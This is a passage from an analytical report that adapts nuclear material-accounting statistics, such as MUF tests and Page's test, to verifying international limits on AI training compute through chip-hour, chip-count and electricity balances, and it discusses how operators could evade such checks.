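| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
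| 6.0 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

A heavier penalty makes diversion rarer, but at first it makes *undetected* diversion more common. With a = 0.8, an alarm hurts the inspector almost as much as an undetected diversion. As in the one-period game, a heavier penalty leads the inspector to raise fewer alarms and miss a larger share of diversions. Up to a penalty of about 2.8, the non-detection probability rises faster than the diversion probability falls. The inspector's expected loss still falls throughout, from 0.78 to 0.42.

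These probabilities describe a difficult case, since the false alarm and detection rates imply that one period's MUF has a standard deviation as large as the entire diversion. The diversion probability also depends heavily on a. With a penalty of 1.2, it is 70% for a = 0.8 but 6% for a = 0.1, while the false alarm probability is about 15% in both cases.

The extra loss from early diversion, d, affects the timing of diversion more than its probability. When d rises from 0.05 to 0.6 at a penalty of 6, the inspector lowers its first threshold from 4.9 to 2.6 significant quantities, and the operator takes 43% of the material in the first period instead of 50%. But the probability of diversion falls only from 41% to 40%, and the probability of undetected diversion from 35% to 34%.

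### Tests for frequent balances

Nobody has solved this game for a plant that closes its balance every week. Inspectors can instead use *sequential tests*, which can raise an alarm after any balance. Some come from industrial quality control, where engineers want to stop a faulty production line quickly.

As with monthly balances, each test needs a much lower false alarm probability than a single annual test. To keep the overall probability at 5% across 60 independent tests, each test's must be about 0.09%. If the balances continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually, so quality engineers use the average time between false alarms instead of the overall probability.

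The simplest sequential test compares CUMUF with a threshold after every balance. A loss in an early period stays in the running sum, where every later check can detect it, so the operator's best reply is to make the whole diversion in the last period. For the 10-tonne plant, Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that this test's guaranteed detection probability is less than ten percentage points below that of a single test at the end.

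Other tests use *MUF residuals*, which are the differences between each MUF and the value that the inspector would predict from the earlier ones. In the three-period plant, after a MUF₁ of 3 kg the inspector would predict a MUF₂ of −1.44 kg, because an error in the shared stocktaking probably contributed to the 3 kg. The residual for the second period is MUF₂ + 0.48 × MUF₁. Its standard deviation is 2.5 kg, compared with 2.9 kg for MUF₂, so a sudden loss in that period is easier to detect. Dividing each residual by its standard deviation gives a series of independent values on the same scale, known as *SITMUF* (standardised, independently transformed MUF).

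*Page's test*, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is meant for losses that begin at an unknown time. It keeps a score S, which starts at zero. After each new value x, the inspector calculates

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

and raises an alarm if S exceeds a limit h. The constant k usually lies halfway between the average value for an honest plant and the average for the loss that the inspector wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, standardised residuals of 0.2, −0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.9 produce scores of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.7, 3.0 and 4.4. The sixth balance causes an alarm, although no single residual reached 2. Because the score cannot fall below zero, apparent gains before the theft began do not offset the later losses.

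Avenhaus and colleagues compared these tests over 60 weekly balances of the 10-tonne plant, with an overall false alarm probability of 5%:

| Loss | Best test if the inspector knew the pattern | CUMUF after every balance | Page's test on MUF | Each residual separately | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two blocks of six weeks | 99.9% | 9% | 9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg in eight single weeks, five weeks apart | 99.9% | 9% | 9% | 55% | 99.9% |
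| 50 kg over 40 weeks, from the 11th | 99.9% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% |
| 50 kg spread over all 60 weeks | 9% | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 kg spread over all 60 weeks | 94% | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% |

Residual tests are far better when the loss starts, stops or comes in bursts. When the first block of thefts began in the tenth week, they raised an alarm in about the 14th week on average. But if the operator takes a similar amount every week from the beginning, the tests do no better than chance at 50 kg. A steady loss looks just like a systematic error, so the prediction comes to include it, which removes it from the residual. When the modelled theft lasted from the first week to the 40th, the residual tests gave little indication of it until it stopped.

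Tests on MUF itself are better at detecting a steady loss, but only if it is very large. Avenhaus and colleagues recommend combining a test on the sum with a test on the residuals and dividing the permitted false alarm probability between them. This works for most of the patterns they studied, but neither test is good at detecting a loss of 50 kg, more than six significant quantities, taken evenly over 60 weeks.

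The 96% in the third row should also be treated with caution, because the calculation assumes that the inspector knows the covariance matrix exactly and that systematic errors stay constant for all 60 weeks. If an instrument drifts, the change in its bias looks like the start of a theft. Avenhaus and colleagues left the effect of errors in the matrix for further study. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, later accounted for these errors when they compared annual CUMUF tests with more frequent tests, and concluded that tests which can raise an alarm as the data arrive suit frequent accounting. Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues, in *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, likewise expect residuals to be relatively sensitive to losses, based on simulations of a large plant making mixed plutonium and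 uranium fuel.

Real plants rarely measure everything as often as these models assume. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015) gives the example of THORP, a British reprocessing plant, where staff measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to calculate a full balance even once a week. About once a day, they instead estimated the concentrations from the density of the solution. An operator could hide a theft from these estimates by replacing the stolen solution with another liquid of the same density. If it did so within a day, the concentrations downstream could be back to normal by the next monthly measurement.

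The same paper recommends checking residuals frequently but deciding only once a year whether to raise an alarm, since many plants already shut down and clean out their equipment annually. It also warns that tests tied to fixed periods are weaker against thefts that cross from one period into the next. In the plant with σ = 3 kg, an operator that takes 4 kg in December and 4 kg in January faces two annual tests, each with a 38% chance of detecting the loss. The chance that at least one test detects it is about 68%, compared with 85% if the operator takes all 8 kg in the same year.

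### False records that have to stay consistent

The comparison of tests for the 10-tonne plant assumed that the operator's data were true. This assumption is normal in domestic accounting. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, points out that domestic authorities do not consider the possibility that the plant itself might alter its records. International inspectors have to consider it, and frequent balances give them more data to verify.

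Repeated stocktakings also make some falsifications harder to maintain. Suppose the operator takes 8 kg in the first period and overstates the closing stock by 8 kg, so that MUF₁ is zero. The false figure becomes the opening stock for the second period. If the operator reports the second closing stock truthfully, the missing 8 kg appears in MUF₂. To prevent this, the operator has to overstate the stock by 8 kg at every later stocktaking, and each one gives the inspector another chance to find the false items. In the store with ten empty containers among 1,000, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 60% chance of missing all ten. With a fresh sample at each of three stocktakings, the chance of missing them every time falls to 21%.

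If an operator hides a theft by overstating the stock, the overstatement must equal the total stolen so far, even when the theft is spread over many months. An operator who takes 1 kg a month must overstate the stock by 1 kg after one month, 2 kg after two and 8 kg after eight. An operator who instead overstates shipments can add 1 kg to each month's figure without changing earlier entries, though the recipient's records will show that less material arrived.

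Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, include this need for consistency in their analysis of a sequence of balances. They find that MUF−D, the best statistic for one period under suitable assumptions, is no longer optimal. The best test uses the *Z-statistic*, a combination of MUF and D weighted by their variances, which the statistician John Jaech had proposed earlier. A likely reason is that consistency leaves the operator fewer ways to divide a theft between MUF and D, so the inspector can rely more on whichever is more precise. Avenhaus and Leitner think that designers of fast accounting systems also need to know this test, as a benchmark for how much detection probability they give up in exchange for an earlier alarm.

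## What can be balanced in a data centre

Material balance accounting suits plutonium because plutonium does not vanish and an inspector can weigh it again if the first figure looks wrong. No single quantity in a data centre has both properties, whether the inspector tries to balance the chips, the hours they run, the operations they perform or the electricity they use.

| Quantity | Is it conserved? | Can the operator store it? | Boundary | Source of the figures |
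|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, apart from breakage | Yes | A building, a company or a country | Sales records and counts |
| Chip-hours | The supply is fixed, but unused hours expire | No | A group of declared chips | Meters on the servers |
| Operations | No | No, only their results | A workload, wherever it runs | The operator's logs and repeated calculations |
| Energy | Yes | Only briefly, in batteries | An electricity meter | The utility or the inspector |

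Chips are the part of a data centre most like the sealed fuel assemblies in a nuclear store. Each chip has a serial number and is either in the building or not, so any discrepancy between the records and the count needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues note that if an agreement only limits how many chips a party may own, the inspector does not need to check what the chips do. However, most proposed rules concern how chips are used, and a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one.

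Chip-hours measure use. In 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator cannot increase that supply without adding chips, and it cannot save any of it for later, so the balance has no opening or closing stock. The operator therefore cannot hide missing chip-hours by overstating the closing stock. Successive balances also no longer share a stocktaking, so an error in one month does not reverse itself in the next. The drawback is that inspectors cannot recount last month's chip-hours when a balance looks wrong. The IAEA often responds to an ambiguous result by having the plant's stock measured again, but a data centre inspector has only the readings and records that already exist.

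Operations are not conserved. Two operators can train equally good models using very different numbers of operations, and a chip can perform the same operation twice. Operations leave no stock behind, but their results can be saved and reused. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training can resume months later at another site. An operator could therefore split a forbidden training run into monthly pieces, much like a diversion of plutonium spread over several balance periods. Results can also be reused through *synthetic data*, which one model generates to train another. The new model benefits from the operations used on the old one, but those operations are not included in its own count.

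*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for secure devices that would sit beside AI chips and enforce rules on them, proposes one countermeasure. The devices would log the operations behind each piece of work and record the size and hash (a short identifying code) of any data from outside. The operator would have to explain such data to an auditor or else receive it only after a delay. A delay of seconds might be enough to stop separate groups of chips from working on one model at the same time. To stop an operator from joining one large workload to the next, the delay might have to last months. Few honest developers could tolerate that, because they also reuse checkpoints and generated data.

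Energy is strictly conserved. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the power meters against the cooling equipment and the heat given off, and looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the workload, so energy use is better evidence that the chips were running than of how much they computed.

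Chip-hours are the natural unit for the balance. The number of chips determines how many chip-hours are available, electricity meters show which were active, and the declared operations must account for the active ones.

### The chip-hour balance

Earlier writers used *compute accounting* to mean estimating how much compute a customer uses on a cluster. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues widened the term. In their definition, the inspector also checks that declared uses account for a high fraction of the total, because the operator then cannot have made large undeclared use of those chips. In chip-hours, the balance is

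unexplained hours = available hours − idle hours − hours explained by verified declared uses.

Available hours are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period. The inspector has to measure idle hours with its own instruments, since an operator could pass off secret work as idle time. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that supplies power to each server, and protecting the meter with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of them to check that they do nothing else. A simple meter may be good enough, because it only has to distinguish a working chip from an idle one.

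The boundary can be drawn around a developer instead of a building. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, so a balance for either has to cover parts of several clouds. Renting helps the inspector because the cloud company keeps its own record of what it supplied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of these records. For each customer, the cloud company would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. If it cannot measure utilisation, it can use a default value and the chip-hours on the bill. The result is only one side of a balance, but a customer who falsifies its own records would also need the cloud company's records to match.

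### Turning declared work into hours

To calculate how many hours a declared workload accounts for, the inspector needs to know how efficiently the chips ran. *Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed spent on operations that the model needs, each counted once. *Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) also includes repeated operations. Chips often repeat operations in training because recalculating an intermediate result can be faster than fetching it from memory. A training step consists of a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations. If the chips run each forward pass twice, they do four units of work for every three that the model needs, so an MFU of 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%.

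Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. One of them, option B, starts from the chips' power draw and infers operations from it. In option A, the inspector counts active chip-hours and calculates how many of them the declared work should have taken:

explained hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU).

The formula counts only the operations the model needs, so an operator gains nothing by declaring repeated ones. The inspector must separately verify that the declared workload took place, and must choose high values for peak speed and MFU, since a low value of either overstates the hours the work required.

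An error in the peak speed, like a badly calibrated tank, biases the balance in the same direction every period. If the inspector's figure is 10% too low, the explained hours come out 11% too high. A chip maker from the operator's own country might deliberately understate the speed, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart layer by layer and scanning them. Peak speed also depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. An operator who claims to calculate in 16-bit format but uses 8-bit could therefore finish in roughly half the time.

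MFU is harder to determine than peak speed because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and programming.

### The operator chooses its own efficiency

Suppose the site with 10,000 chips is idle for 1.2 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours and active for the other 6 million. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the first section. An honest operator trains models at an MFU of 40% and declares all the work, 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspector assumes an MFU of 50%, at which this work would take only 4.8 million chip-hours. This leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, a fifth of the active chip-hours, unexplained even though the operator has hidden nothing.

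Suppose an operator at an identical site actually reaches 50%. It finishes the same declared work in 4.8 million chip-hours, claims that the work took all 6 million at 40%, and secretly uses the remaining 1.2 million. That is enough for 2.16 × 10²⁴ operations a month, or a training run of 10²⁵ operations in less than five months. The inspector sees the same number of chips, active hours, declared operations and unexplained hours at both sites. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no threshold can separate the honest site from the dishonest one.

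This is the main difference from the nuclear case. At an honest plutonium plant, MUF averages zero or a fairly stable process loss, and it varies because of instruments whose errors the inspector can study. At an honest data centre, the unexplained share of the active hours is

1 − (real MFU / assumed MFU),

and the operator determines the real MFU through the way it writes its software and designs its models. Random variation matters much less. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 model. A standard deviation calculated from such variation would be small, but it would describe the scatter around an average that the inspector does not know.

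False alarms also follow a different pattern. At an honest plutonium plant they come at random. If the inspector tolerates 10% unexplained hours and assumes an MFU of 50%, however, an honest data centre that runs at 40% sets off an alarm every month until it improves its software or the inspector changes the assumption. Lowering the assumed MFU helps the honest site but gives a more efficient one room to cheat:

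| Assumed MFU | Unexplained hours at an honest site with a real MFU of 40% | Hours that a site with a real MFU of 50% can use secretly while leaving none unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 45% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Adding up several months does not help. The honest site's unexplained hours accumulate at the same rate as the dishonest site's.

Baker and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggest several remedies. The inspector should assume the best MFU that operators achieve in practice on similar work, not a much higher theoretical value. If the inspector assumed an MFU of 60%, for example, an honest site that reached 50% would leave 17% of its hours unexplained. The inspector can also refine the estimate with mathematical models of the workload and the cluster.

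It could also help an inefficient operator catch up. If the honest site raised its MFU from 40% to 48%, its unexplained share would fall from 20% to 4%, and it would need a sixth fewer chip-hours for the same work. This would mean giving technology to a possible rival, though Baker and colleagues think payment could make that more acceptable. They add that the transfer would be limited, because training runs commonly reach an MFU of about 50% already and the theoretical maximum is 100%.

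These remedies should work reasonably well for ordinary training runs on familiar chips. They help less with services that may have to run their chips well below their best rate to answer users quickly, and with new types of model, which have no earlier runs for comparison. The developer with the best engineers will also tend to know more than the inspector about the achievable MFU, and its secret work would probably matter most.

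### Matching hours to physical signatures

In option C, the inspector doesn't need to assume an MFU. As a chip works through a task, its power draw and data traffic rise and fall in a pattern that Baker and colleagues call a *physical signature*. The inspector works out what pattern a verified workload should produce and counts an hour as explained only if the measurements fit. A slow but honest operator can then account for its hours, because the measurements will fit the pattern expected of slow work. The method can also support option A, because an unexpected pattern may show that an operator has found a way to run its declared work faster than the inspector assumed.

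The inspector can learn what pattern to expect by running the workload on similar chips in a secure cluster or by calculating the pattern from a model of the workload. If the inspector uses a cluster, someone may have tampered with its chips. The main danger is that an operator might squeeze the declared work into fewer hours without changing its signature, then use the freed time for secret work with the same signature. Baker and colleagues leave open whether this is feasible. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to classify chip activity from measurements such as power consumption if a well-resourced state tried to mislead them. They think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because it would give inspectors correctly labelled examples.

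Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to restrict what the chips can do. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry text to and from a finished model, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. If a rule concerns only large training runs, the inspector could leave these chips' hours out of the balance, so fewer hours would need an explanation.

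Some hours go to scientific simulations run on the same chips as AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move this work to other processors, or that the inspector could identify it from its code or its data traffic. Without either measure, a laboratory that mostly simulates the weather would have a large unexplained balance every month.

### Choosing among possible explanations

Measurements may show that a server did one of several things without showing which. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers and two workloads, here called training and inference (running a finished model). The inspector's measurements show that server X performed either 100 training operations or 200 inference operations, and that server Y performed either 200 training operations or 100 inference operations.

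| | Server X | Server Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator declares | 100 training | 100 inference | 100 of each |
| What the servers did | 200 inference | 200 training | 200 of each |

The operator can produce the results of 100 training and 100 inference operations, so its declaration seems to account for both servers, but it has secretly performed another 100 of each. The inspector has reason for suspicion only when considering both halves of the declaration together, because the operator claims to have run each workload on the server that is worse at it.

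Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations to be approximately *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other allocation consistent with the measurements would have produced more of one workload without producing less of the other. An honest operator wants to use its machines well anyway, so the rule should be little burden. At a real site with several generations of chips and thousands of jobs, however, even a careful operator will sometimes put work on the wrong machine. The rule then needs a numerical tolerance for honest mistakes, which a dishonest operator can also use.

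### Following up an unexplained balance

Because an honest operator and a dishonest one can report the same figures, deterrence depends on the investigation that follows. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous finding, from mild to severe. The inspector could ask for clarification, examine the suspicious site or staff more closely, or ask to see details that are normally confidential, including code. At the extreme, it could demand that the operator switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty without waiting for proof, which would deter an operator from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

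The obvious way to check whether a site really runs at 40% is to time a piece of the declared workload. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator may have to submit two versions of its code, one that is easy to check and one that runs at the claimed original speed. An operator could still withhold a faster version and submit a slower one. The inspector would then have to show that the operator could have run the workload faster, which is harder than showing that a container is empty.

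### Counting the chips

The chip-hour balance covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. Each hidden chip can add up to 8,760 chip-hours a year that appear in no balance. The inspector therefore also needs a balance of the chips themselves, for a country or for the whole world:

missing chips = chips in the first census + chips made since − chips scrapped − chips counted now.

A national balance needs additional terms for imports and exports.

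Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. This requires access but no new technology. Inspectors must also check that each item matches its label.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China, then set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance staff to inspect. They allegedly reused some of the replicas to prepare for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance footage allegedly shows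 one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. The charges are accusations that a court has not confirmed.

Inspectors would have exposed such replicas by switching one on, but not by reading the stickers. The formula for sampling falsified items applies unchanged. Suppose a site lists 1,250 servers with eight chips each, and the operator has swapped 125 of the servers for replicas. An inspector who tests 30 servers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one replica.

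### Chips missing from the records

The other terms in the chip balance have to come from production and sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips these records leave unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The figures are probably in *H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's usual unit, in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

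Epoch AI estimates ownership from company earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. Nobody compiled these records for an inspection. Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker delivers it to the immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and it may be weeks or months more before the chip runs anywhere. The headline figures exclude unsold stock, and the data do not include the country where each chip is located. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is about as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

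Comparing senders' and recipients' records can help, as it did with spent fuel at Tokai. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), citing press reports, states that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000, or 37% of receipts, is a kind of MUF. It does not show where the processors went, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

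Epoch AI made that estimate by combining separate estimates of how many smuggled chips left legal supply chains and how many reached buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so it expected the two figures to roughly agree. It estimated the departures by adding up alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents and correcting for false allegations and undetected cases. It estimated the arrivals by multiplying the estimated number of sellers in China by their estimated sales. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, and the combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

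Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS, a Washington think tank, covered only 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its figures to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

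The estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work, and much of the evidence is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's figure depends heavily on its guess that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives a similarly wide range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

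There is little doubt that large-scale smuggling exists. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, followed diverted chips through six months of government records and considers its own total almost certainly too low. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Cirrone, 2026). But the owner of a smuggled chip would not necessarily hide it from an international inspector. The owner broke an American export rule, and might well declare the chip under a later agreement that offered something in return. Smuggling estimates are therefore better evidence of how many chips can go missing from sellers' records than of how many a state would conceal.

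### Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a *chain of custody* that tracks each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a monitored data centre. If a factory did not allow tracking, the parties would have to stop its production. With this tracking, the chip balance would have reliable figures for all chips made after the agreement began.

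Chips made earlier require a census. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census could easily reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres. By Epoch AI's count, five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Perfect coverage would be much harder, since a government could press companies under its control to falsify their records. A chip that its owner leaves out of the first census never enters the balance, like plutonium that an operator removes before the opening stocktaking.

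The inspector then has to look for the hidden chips directly. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need large water-cooled equipment that is unusual on a small building. In the test they cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

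Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. An operator could then divide 10,000 chips among ten buildings, each too small to stand out.

The danger of a hidden site depends on the limit in the agreement. In four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits on training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed of the example chip and an MFU of 40%, 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

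## Estimating computation from electricity use

Electricity meters appeal to inspectors because they sit outside the chips and run none of the operator's software. Option B, one of the accounting methods that Baker and colleagues propose, uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed. If the meter covers a whole site, the calculation has two steps:

chip energy = site energy − energy for cooling and other equipment

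operations = chip energy × operations per joule.

The site in the previous section has 10,000 chips, which are active for 6 million chip-hours in a month. If the meter reads 7,000 MWh for that month, and cooling, networks, ordinary processors and idle chips use 2,800 MWh of it, the active chips use 4,200 MWh, or 1.51 × 10¹³ joules. At 7.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, they perform 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations.

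Subtracting the other equipment's estimated energy from the metered total adds a modest error. If, for illustration, the meter is off by 0.5% and the estimate by 5%, the errors are 35 and 140 MWh, which combine to 3.4% of the chip energy. Both errors are systematic, but metering the chips' own supply removes the larger one. The conversion from joules to operations is much less certain.

### Option B

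Power and efficiency change over time, so Baker and colleagues write the total as an integral over the period from t₁ to t₂:

operations = ∫ P(t) × k(M(t)) dt.

P(t) is the chips' power draw, and k is the number of operations per joule. M(t) is everything the inspector can measure that affects k, such as temperature, cooling, wear and the results of reference runs on similar chips. In practice, the inspector would divide the month into short intervals, estimate the operations in each and add them up. A chip that draws 700 W for one second at the efficiency above contributes 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

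This total includes repeated operations, whereas the operator declares each operation once. The inspector therefore converts the declaration:

explained hardware operations = declared model operations × HFU/MFU.

A higher ratio accounts for more operations, so the inspector has to cap it. The example site declares 8.64 × 10²⁴ model operations and runs every forward pass twice. Its ratio is therefore 4/3, which accounts for all 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations. But with a cap of 4/3, an operator that avoids the repetition can secretly perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ other operations. A cap of 1 prevents this, but then an honest operator has to stop repeating operations or leave a quarter of its total unexplained. Baker and colleagues expect a ban on repetition to make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no repetition, so option B suits it better.

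In training, a cap of 1 also conflicts with option A, the method that starts from chip-hours. Option A assumes the operator trains as fast as possible, which often means repeating operations.

### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy mainly by switching transistors, and the energy per operation depends on how many switch, how much charge they move and the square of the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, by multiplying matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip many bits.

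The number format had the largest effect, but the data also mattered within a single format. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) linked a chip's power to how much the values change from one row or column of a matrix to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an A100 experiment in which the chip drew 67% more power and ran 4% slower with random values than with fixed ones, which works out to about 74% more energy per operation.

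Memory location made little difference in the A100 test because large matrix multiplications reuse their data heavily, but moving data can still matter. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that data movement took 17.9% of the energy of one matrix multiplication on a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, with standard software. A rewritten program reduced that share to 12.6% and the total energy by 5.5%. Both programs kept the chip near its 1,000 W limit, so a meter would have shown about the same power for each, although the rewritten one performed more operations per second.

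A faster clock needs a higher voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock and assumed that it changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, varied the power limit on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, running the same calculation on 16 chips at once. Between 500 W and 700 W, each extra 100 W added about 10% to the speed, so a 40% increase in power raised the speed by about 21% and reduced operations per joule by about 14%.

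Operators choose these settings, and the effect on energy use can be very steady. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), a controller cut the daily energy use of a pair of chips answering user requests by 32.3%. Over three days, the saving averaged 7.39 kWh a day, with a standard deviation of 0.02 kWh. As with MFU, this small scatter does not include the much larger uncertainty about the operator's choices.

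Temperature has a smaller effect. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes a daily 1–2% swing in training throughput to midday heat, which affected the chips' clock speeds and voltages. If the chips drew constant power, their operations per joule varied by the same 1–2%.

Chips of the same model also differ. *PACER* (2026) lists manufacturing, the environment and each chip's own power management as causes. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. Ujeniya and colleagues found one H200 whose memory consistently drew about 10% more power than the others'. These differences largely cancel out at a big site. If 10,000 chips deviate independently by 3%, their average deviates by 0.03%.

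| Source of error | Size | Random or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Site meter | 0.5% (assumed) | Shared by every chip |
| Cooling and other equipment | 3.3% of chip energy (assumed) | Shared by every chip |
| Number format | Factor of 13.5 | Shared by all chips on the same job; the operator chooses it |
| Data values | Factor of 1.9 | Shared by all chips on the same job; the operator can choose them |
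| Clock and voltage | Factor of 1.5 (assumed); 14% between 500 W and 700 W | Mostly shared; the operator can choose them |
| Memory traffic | 4% on an A100; 5.5% between two programs on a B200 | Shared by all chips running the same program |
| Time of day | 1–2% | Shared across the site, but partly cancels over a full day |
| Differences between chips | 2–3% | Mostly individual, so they cancel |

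These errors are much smaller when the inspector knows what a chip did. Given counts of the chip's internal events, such as calculations and data transfers, Liu and colleagues predict energy use on a B200 with an average error of 0.69%. Baker and colleagues also think small errors may be feasible for any *given* workload. But a suspicious inspector does not know the workload. If the inspector of the example site knows only that each operation took between 0.9 and 1.8 picojoules, the 4,200 MWh could represent between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.68 × 10²⁵ operations. The gap between those two figures equals most of a 10²⁵-operation training run every month.

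### A cheat that matches the meter reading

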